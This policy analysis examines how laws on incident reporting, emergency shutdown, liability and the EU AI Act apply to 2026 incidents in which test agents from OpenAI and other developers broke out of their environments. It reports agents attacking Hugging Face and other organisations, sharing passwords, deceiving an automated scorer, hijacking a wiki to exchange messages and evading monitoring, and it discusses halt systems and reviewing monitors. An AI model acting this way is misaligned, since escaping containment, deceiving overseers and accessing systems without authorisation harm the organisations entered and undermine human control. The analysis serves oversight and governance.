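| Rule | What companies must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen models, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer outside tests | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
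| Amended RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Broadly similar incidents | New York State | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the Code sets 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
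| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, once the duties apply | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | National authorities | 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure |

KQED found that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack injured nobody and the law excludes this kind of safety test. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, still considers it strong but says the work is not finished.

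A shorter deadline would have made little difference in July. OpenAI announced its role the day after it made the connection, faster than any of these rules would have required. The delay came earlier, while the company did not realise what its agents were doing. Deadlines usually run from the moment a company learns of an incident, so a company that never looks for incidents has nothing to report. Anthropic found its own incidents only after it decided to search its old test records. Requiring companies to search their records regularly might therefore reveal more incidents than a 72-hour deadline would.

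Warnings that come before any harm, such as OpenAI's message board in May, are the most useful reports for prevention, but these laws mostly don't cover them. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behaviour, which is more than regulators could study. Companies could report break-ins and escapes individually, and send a regular count of lesser cases with a few examples.

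Reports to a government don't necessarily reach the victim. Many data breach laws require a company to tell people when someone has stolen their information. Anthropic voluntarily told the organisations its agents had entered, and a similar rule for agents would have required it to do so.

### Why did the agent do it?

A report that an agent broke into a server doesn't explain why it did so. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the questions METR thinks these investigations should answer, including whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, which training runs encouraged the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fix would deal with the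 cause.

To investigate an incident fully, researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. Its own short review at OpenAI did not cover training.

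Rerunning the model could also help a court establish what caused the harm. Suppose researchers repeated the warehouse break-in, and the agent entered the server in 40 of 100 runs without a filter but in only one of 100 with it. The missing filter would then very probably have caused the original break-in. Few victims could produce such evidence without access to the model.

A company has good reasons to limit this access, since its training data is valuable and its records may reveal security weaknesses. It may also fear that its admissions will help people sue it. That fear is realistic, because LASST's complaint draws heavily on OpenAI's technical report and METR's review. If candid reports lead to lawsuits, companies may publish less after later incidents.

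Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by letting investigators use a company's explanations but barring their use in lawsuits. Victims could still obtain the original logs. US law similarly bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports in claims for damages. Investigators would also need legal power to demand evidence. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and complains that it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

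### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lawsuits and investigations take too long to stop an agent that is still causing harm. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to stop such an agent. In August, Lieu called for the bill to pass in 2026 (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists it as still in committee.

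Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million. The department would have to update these definitions every year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after deciding that at least one of these incidents had occurred:

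- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- behaviour its developer or operator did not intend that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms
- a loss of control, meaning that the system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The order would have to be proportionate. The measures suggested in the bill range from slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities to suspending it or shutting it down completely. A company could also move essential services to a backup or an earlier version. It would have to preserve the model and its records for investigators. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could also go to court, but asking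 for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes incidents in red-teaming or other structured testing. The drafters may not have expected such a case, since the text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ends when agents leave the controlled environment, but Congress could easily make this explicit. The bill would also give companies 15 days to report an incident, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for less than three days.

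Some of the triggers are very broad. If even a small share of the monitoring evasion found in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* met the bill's definition of concealment, the Secretary could justify an order against almost any large developer at almost any time. The proportionality requirement would be the main protection against abuse. Congress could add another by requiring evidence that the concealment threatened serious harm.

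Other governments are uneasy about Washington's control over models used around the world, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The Trump administration has argued more generally that heavy restrictions could make US companies less competitive. Supporters of the bill can reply that the government already restricts models without it. The Commerce Department used export controls to limit access to two Anthropic models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A statute with defined triggers and a right of appeal could make such decisions more predictable.

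Shutting down a model can cause harm if hospitals or power companies depend on it. The bill requires the department to consider this risk. A backup that the operator has tested would reduce it. A shutdown also can't undo harm already done or stop copies that other people have downloaded.

### Firms that cannot pay and victims who never notice

The threat of a lawsuit works best when a company expects to pay for all the harm it causes, but it may expect to pay much less. Suppose an agent causes harm H with probability p, the victim notices and wins with probability q, and the company has assets A. The expected harm is p × H, but the company's expected payment is only p × q × H, or p × q × A if the harm is greater than its assets.

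In the warehouse case, the harm H is $200,000. If the delivery company has only $50,000, and half of such victims notice the break-in and win in court, the company expects to pay $25,000 per break-in. That is an eighth of the harm, so the company has too little reason to spend money on precautions.

Compulsory insurance can compensate victims when a company lacks the assets to pay them. Insurers could charge more for an agent with unrestricted internet access, or refuse to cover it. They would then do some of a regulator's work, with their own money at risk. But to set prices they need to know how often agents fail, and tests give poor estimates for rare failures. Incident reports would help, though agents change so quickly that figures from a year ago may not apply to current models.

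Unnoticed harm is a more serious problem, since insurance pays nothing to a victim who doesn't make a claim. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's agents entered did not know about it until Anthropic told them. Duties to search logs and notify victims would make victims more likely to learn of the harm, but they depend on companies finding evidence against themselves. Fines for concealment would have to be much larger than the likely damages, or hiding an incident could still be cheaper than reporting it.

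Even a victim who notices the harm may be unable to prove what happened. Fifteen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the July incident, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. Such requests would be less important if the law required companies to keep logs. If a company failed to keep them, a court could presume that the missing logs would have supported the victim.

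None of these remedies is enough for a catastrophe. Money can't bring back the dead, and a company that owes ten times what it owns can pay only a tenth of the debt before it goes bankrupt. The complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies cites a November filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

US nuclear law is a partial model for AI liability. Reactor operators must buy insurance and, if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, contribute to a shared fund, but the law also caps what they owe. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, which would give each of them a reason to worry about the others' safety. The law professor Gabriel Weil has instead proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller incidents that could easily have been disasters. The company responsible would then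 pay for the risk before a disaster left it unable to, but a jury would have to estimate how close the incident came to disaster.

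## Do the rules reach agents that have not been released?

The most serious agent incidents of 2026 happened during tests, but many AI laws take effect only when a company sells or releases a product. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a duty that begins at release would never have applied to that model. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta became the third major AI company in August to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing.

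Internal use means that a developer runs a model for testing, research or staff work before releasing it, or without releasing it at all. It can last a long time. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public got it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect the models developers use internally to be more capable than the public ones in most cases, and sometimes to have fewer safeguards.

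### The EU's first inquiries

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. The Office can now demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office prefers to start with technical discussions and may use these powers if those are not enough.

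OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Office documents voluntarily after their incidents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

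*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission also wants to know whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. It says it is still assessing the companies' replies, and it has not found that either company broke the law.

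### The exemption for research

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly doesn't apply to testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. Küsters also concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

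Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports the opposing view, which an unnamed Commission official gave to Euronews. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for changing the law, but it doesn't fit the current wording well. The exemption ends when a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service, and companies normally do both on purpose. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent was put into service because it escaped. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did act on real systems, but OpenAI had meant its test to stay in a sealed environment.

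The Commission has another argument that doesn't depend on the escape. Under Article 55, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale or use. Several other passages point the same way:

- A recital, which is an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the law, tells providers to report a serious incident that "the development or use of the model" causes.
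- Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first release.
- Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.
- The Code of Practice requires signatories to assess risks along the entire life of a model, including its development.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests that officials are considering this argument.

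Other parts of the Act support the companies. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release, and under another recital the duties apply once a model is on the market. These passages can be reconciled by reading the Act as requiring a developer that brings a model to market to have managed the risks of developing it. The developer would then have no such duties for a model that never reaches the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* identifies this as the gap in the European rules.

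On that reading, the law would treat the two models behind the attack differently. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* stresses that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product available in Europe. If it was already on sale there when the tests began, OpenAI can't easily rely on an exemption for work done before release. The Commission therefore has a reasonable case over Sol, but Sol ran only about 5% of the agents involved. Its case over the other model, which did most of the damage, is difficult. The Commission could still use its powers over Sol to ask how OpenAI ran the whole test.

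OpenAI has filed an incident report with the Commission about a different case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the takeover happened in the spring, and a Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported it "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires. The filing doesn't show that OpenAI accepts the Commission's view of the law, since a company might report an incident just to be safe.

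### When staff start using a model

Pistillo, of Apollo Research, argues that the Act could cover a model that only the developer's own staff use. The definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Under a recital, a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into such a system. The Act could then cover a coding agent that a company gave to its engineers in Dublin, even if the company never sold it.

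This argument has gaps. The same recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could also limit the agent to its staff in California, although the Act might still apply if staff in Europe used the agent's output. Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as exempting the period before any deployment, to staff or the public. The attack on Hugging Face came from a test, and even this fairly broad reading could leave out a test that took place before staff began using the model.

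Pistillo also asks what would happen if the Act did not cover general-purpose models in internal use. It could then apply to a developer's weaker, specialised systems but not to its most capable ones. That would be a strange result for a law concerned with systemic risk, but courts can't always use a law's purpose to correct bad drafting.

A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". To interpret this, Pistillo looks at EU chemicals law, which relaxes some rules for scientific research. The relaxed rules apply only to quantities under one tonne a year, used in controlled conditions with measures to limit people's exposure. Lawmakers could add a similar condition to the AI Act, so that tests were exempt only while the developer kept them contained. This would give the Commission's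 comparison with a virus a firmer legal basis.

### Internal use in American law

Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. The attack on Hugging Face could qualify only under the category that covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to produce it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

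KQED read California's law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less sure, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's later finding that the agents tried to deceive an automated scorer makes it easier to argue that deception occurred. It would still be hard to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial loss.

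California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. They therefore have to plan for an agent getting out of control inside the company, but may not have to tell the state if this happens.

In Congress, the MONITOR Act would require approval only for release, and the AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend internal use, but only in an emergency. The SAFE AI Act draft would do the most to cover unreleased agents, because government evaluators would test models before internal use. But if "internal use" in the final bill meant only staff work, evaluators could test a model after the developer had run its own hacking tests. To deal with an incident like July's, the government would have to inspect the test environment as well as the model.

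Arnold and Llerena recommend regular reports on unreleased models, with a short notice first if an incident is urgent. They warn against requiring a report only when a company carries out a risk assessment, because the company could avoid reporting by doing fewer or weaker assessments. Laseter, quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), worries that rules could discourage companies from reporting voluntarily. Letting companies combine and anonymise their less serious cases, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, would reduce this risk.

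### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far relied largely on voluntary commitments. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

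An auditor who can examine a company's internal controls could cover unreleased models without anyone first having to decide whether a model is on the market, which is an advantage over the EU's rules. But a company that limited what its auditor could see would be breaking a promise rather than a law, unless Congress made the commitments binding. It is also hard for the public to judge the government's own work in this area. In August, the White House reviewed a model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and decided not to publish it, according to the headlines that Nolan lists.

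### What the companies changed

OpenAI has stopped some of its internal work at least three times since July. It reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused access to a model trained to work for long periods, after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. Staff use therefore served as a further test, but one in which the model could reach real systems.

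In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold afterwards. It was also rewriting its main safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed break-ins during tests in which some of its safeguards were off, so its argument was difficult to accept without more evidence.

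OpenAI's August work did not close every gap. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. The response was still much better than in June, when on-call staff let the run continue.

OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers around that training. A model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which set out the evidence that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The review before staff use is particularly valuable because most laws have no checkpoint at that stage. However, the attack on Hugging Face happened during evaluation, so this review might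 have come too late to prevent it.

A central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but someone first has to notice the problem and give the order. The OpenAI technical report on the attack sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The agents took almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so a response within an hour would probably have prevented most of the damage, provided the monitoring had detected the activity early enough.

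Since its own incidents, Anthropic has promised to monitor test records continuously and to check the outside firms that build its test environments more closely. It argues that these environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

### What outsiders can check

Customers can try a released model, but they can't see whether a training run has stopped or how often staff ignore an alert. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings about the July attack. Like the review by METR and Redwood Research, that work examined an incident that was already public.

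A company's written policies may also leave out unreleased models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's law and the EU AI Act, applies its risk process to models OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI followed this document could miss a dangerous test that the document didn't cover.

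Auditors could learn more by running drills. For example, they could run a harmless program that imitates an escaping agent, without warning the staff on duty, and time how long the company takes to stop it. They could also check whether every model running on the company's computers had passed a review. The AI Office could ask for the results of such drills under its power to request information, at least for models the Act covers.

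### Would the safeguards on released products have worked?

Both companies claim that the safeguards on their released products would have caught or blocked what their agents did. Anthropic has not published a test of this claim. OpenAI gives more evidence, reporting that its filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. In its preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined.

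The result for the filters is less reassuring than it sounds, because they would have blocked the permitted work along with the attack on Hugging Face. ExploitGym requires models to write working attacks, which the filters are meant to prevent. With the filters on, OpenAI would have learned little from the test about how well its models could hack.

The reviewing model is more relevant because it could, in principle, let an agent attack its assigned target and stop it from attacking anything else. But it would have flagged most, but not all, of the dangerous actions. The agents shared passwords and methods on their message board, so one missed action could have given hundreds of other agents a way in.

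If the companies are right, the same model is much safer in a public product than in a laboratory with its filters off. This supports the case for laws that consider where agents run. But lists of sensitive sectors leave out the test laboratory, where these incidents happened. A legislature that regulates agents in hospitals and banks has good reason to add hacking tests with the filters off to its list.

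Safeguards on released products don't guarantee protection either, because they vary between companies and address different dangers. For example, a filter against cyberattacks might not have stopped Replit's agent, because it doesn't look like an attack when an authorised user's agent deletes a table.

### Regulating the developer as an organisation

Another way to cover the laboratory is to regulate the company that runs it, instead of particular models or their uses. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Duties would begin when a company passed a size threshold, such as a set amount of total spending on AI research and development. The law could then cover how the company trains, tests, secures and uses its models, whether or not it releases them. Banking supervisors similarly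 examine a bank's controls as a whole instead of approving each loan.

This approach suits the build-up to the July attack, which involved a shared package store and a weak procedure for stopping a run. An inspector responsible for the whole company would have had reason to ask about both, while one who assessed a single model at a time could easily have missed them because neither was a feature of any model.

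California's law and the FRONTIER Act partly target organisations, because they combine a compute threshold for models with revenue or spending thresholds for companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would make the organisation the main focus of regulation.

One objection is that spending is an imperfect measure of danger. A small company with a clever training method could build a dangerous model on a small budget, while a large one could spend billions on harmless products. Lawmakers could keep a rule based on tested capabilities to cover the small company. They would then still need to measure models, but would rely on those measurements less.

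Organisations can also meet their duties only on paper. In June 2026, OpenAI had security tools that raised an alert and staff on call to respond to it, so it might have passed an inspection that only checked whether these existed. Drills would better test whether they worked. With only about five companies to supervise, a regulator could get to know each one well, but its staff might become too sympathetic to firms that could later offer them jobs.

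A rule for large developers would also not cover some of the organisations that test their models, such as AISI and Anthropic's partner Irregular. Lawmakers could allow developers to provide models without filters only to testers who meet a containment standard. That would not work for models with downloadable weights, because a tester can remove the safeguards without asking the developer.

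## What happened when trading algorithms and driverless cars were regulated?

Companies let trading algorithms and driverless cars act without approval for each step years before they used language models as agents. Both technologies failed in public and now have detailed rules. Regulators mostly limit the orders a trading program can send, whatever its design, while driverless cars mostly get permits for particular conditions, such as certain roads and speeds. Neither approach requires measuring the machine's intelligence, so the results are useful evidence about rules on behaviour and deployment contexts.

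### The flash crash of 2010

At its low on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. It recovered much of the loss within minutes. Staff at the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, took almost five months to reconstruct what had happened.

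US regulators found that an investment company had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to US share prices, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, as instructed, although few new buyers had arrived. Futures prices stopped falling after trading paused automatically for five seconds.

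The cause of the crash remained in dispute for years. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. But regulators had acted without waiting for a full explanation. From June 2010, US exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. Since 2013, a newer system has also blocked trades at prices too far from the recent average. Such limits work the same way whether a faulty program, a manipulator or a panic has moved the price.

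### A check on every order

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The SEC proposed it in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it that November. When it adopted the rule, the SEC explained that brokers must have controls to block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appear to be mistakes. The checks must run automatically before an order reaches the market, and they cover both the broker's own trades and its customers', according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule*. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the checks, so a customer can't switch them off.

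Suppose a broker limits a trading desk to $10 million of exposure and the desk's algorithm has used $9.8 million. The broker's software should reject an order for another $500,000, whether the algorithm is a simple formula or a neural network. Nobody has to predict what the algorithm will do or understand why it placed the order.

EU rules that took effect in January 2018 also cover how firms develop their algorithms. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, and a person named by senior management must approve its use. When the algorithm first starts trading, the firm must limit things like the value of its orders and the number of markets it trades in. The firm also needs monitoring that raises alerts within five seconds, and a "kill function" that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders. Unlike a shutdown under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, using the kill function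 doesn't require a government order. The function can't reverse completed trades.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The market access rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when a software error nearly destroyed the US trading firm Knight Capital. Knight's staff had installed new code on seven of eight servers, leaving an obsolete trading function on the eighth. Some customer orders activated this function, which kept trading because it could not detect when it had filled an order. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* describes this failure to detect filled orders as a known defect.

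Knight Capital sent four million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and traded more than 397 million shares, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). It ended up with several billion dollars of unwanted positions. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) puts the loss at more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

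Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares built up, but had not connected the limit to any software that could block orders. If it had, the position would have stopped growing at about $2 million, and even a 20% price change would have cost only about $400,000.

Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning the error before the market opened. The emails were not designed as alerts, but the SEC considered them a chance to fix the problem, according to the Associated Press's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). During the crisis, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. OpenAI's staff missed a similar chance to fix a problem in June 2026.

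The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule, less than 3% of what the error had already cost the firm. Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and it later merged with a rival. Other trading firms therefore had a strong reason to improve their controls even without the fine. AI companies may have less reason to improve theirs, because when an agent breaks into someone else's systems, most of the harm can fall on the owner of those systems.

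### Have the trading limits worked?

Researchers cannot easily count the errors that the market access rule has prevented. The rule took effect for all US brokers at about the same time, so there are no similar unregulated brokers for comparison, and brokers rarely publicise orders that their software blocked. However, the known failures show where the rule is weak.

A broker chooses its own limits, and may set them too high to be useful. In 2016, the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million over such limits. The firm allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that typically traded about 79,000 shares a day. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, still lists unreasonable limits among its examiners' findings in *Market Access Rule*, along with a failure to consider how separate controls work together. It found similar problems in 2022. These findings don't show how many brokers have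 weak controls, but they suggest that a law requiring spending limits for AI agents should also require companies to justify the amounts.

In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London who meant to sell $58 million worth of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion worth before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up with hundreds of warnings without reading them all. British regulators fined the bank about £62 million. A person made the original mistake, but the case supports using hard blocks for an AI agent's most dangerous actions instead of relying on someone to read a warning.

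Researchers know more about market-wide pauses, known as circuit breakers, because they can study trading before and after each one. In March 2020, US share prices fell far enough to trigger a 15-minute pause on four days. An industry working group examined the trading data and concluded that the pauses had worked as intended. It found no significant sign of a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell because they expect a pause. However, all four pauses came from one crisis, exchanges and trading firms were assessing their own system, and nobody could observe how the same days would have gone without the pauses.

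China had a much worse experience in January 2016. Its new system paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it was open for less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the system that day. Many observers thought the small gap between the limits had encouraged traders to sell before the market closed. China's market differs from America's in many other ways, so the two cases don't isolate the effect of that gap. But they suggest that regulators should test what happens as prices approach an automatic limit, as well as after it applies.

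### Permits tied to operating conditions

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets US standards for vehicle design, but states decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads. In California, a company must tell the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the conditions in which its cars can drive safely, including the types of road, speeds and weather. The company must also build the cars so that they cannot drive themselves outside those conditions. This is a deployment-context rule, but it demands more than the EU's rules on high-risk AI, under which a provider can largely rely on a written exclusion.

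California adopted rules in April 2026 that are described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to offer a commercial service. Each stage requires 50,000 miles of testing for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The company must also submit a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations. These requirements set a minimum level of skill, whereas most capability rules for AI models take effect when a model becomes highly skilled.

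The 50,000 test miles California requires at each stage are too few to show that a car is safer than a human driver. By the 3/n calculation for rare failures, driving that far without a serious crash shows only that the rate is probably below one in about 17,000 miles. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did better, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death, 5,000 times the required distance. The test mileage can still expose common problems, but the state has to keep monitoring the cars after it grants a permit.

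### The Cruise suspension

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but also hit her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, which is usually sensible after a crash but in this case dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

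The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise initially showed it a video that ended before the dragging, and it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play officials the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not told them about the dragging.

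Cruise also agreed to pay the federal regulator NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. In November 2024, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business the following month.

The suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads immediately. The DMV did not have to win a lawsuit first, because Cruise needed a permit to operate. But the DMV needed reliable information, and Cruise controlled most of the evidence. OpenAI, by contrast, needed no permit for the cybersecurity test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so no regulator could have stopped the test by suspending a permit.

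### Restrictions in 2026

California's regulators can now respond in more targeted ways. Under the April rules, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. Police can also send a company a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law (California DMV, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements*, 2026). A separate rule penalises companies whose cars obstruct emergency workers for too long (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026).

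| Event | What the company must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency worker calls about a car | Answer | 30 seconds |
| Local officials close an emergency zone to driverless cars | Direct its cars to leave the zone | 2 minutes |
| A car blocks emergency workers | Clear the way or face a penalty | 30 minutes |
| Police issue a notice for an alleged traffic violation | Send the notice to the DMV | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review |

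The police notices, which began on 1 July, carry no fine, according to WheelFront. But The Washington Times (2026) reports that the DMV investigates each notice and can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company can't fix the problem. Losing access to a city could cost a robotaxi company far more than a traffic fine. Lawmakers could copy this arrangement for AI agents by letting anyone who suffers an unauthorised login send a notice to the company responsible, with a copy to the regulator. They would first have to require agents to carry an identifier that can be traced to the company.

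In November, the DMV used its power to restrict where driverless cars operate, after several robotaxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, entered freeway construction zones. Waymo had begun offering public rides on freeways a year earlier. It paused them in May 2026 over similar incidents and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). By late July, its cars were returning to freeways (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

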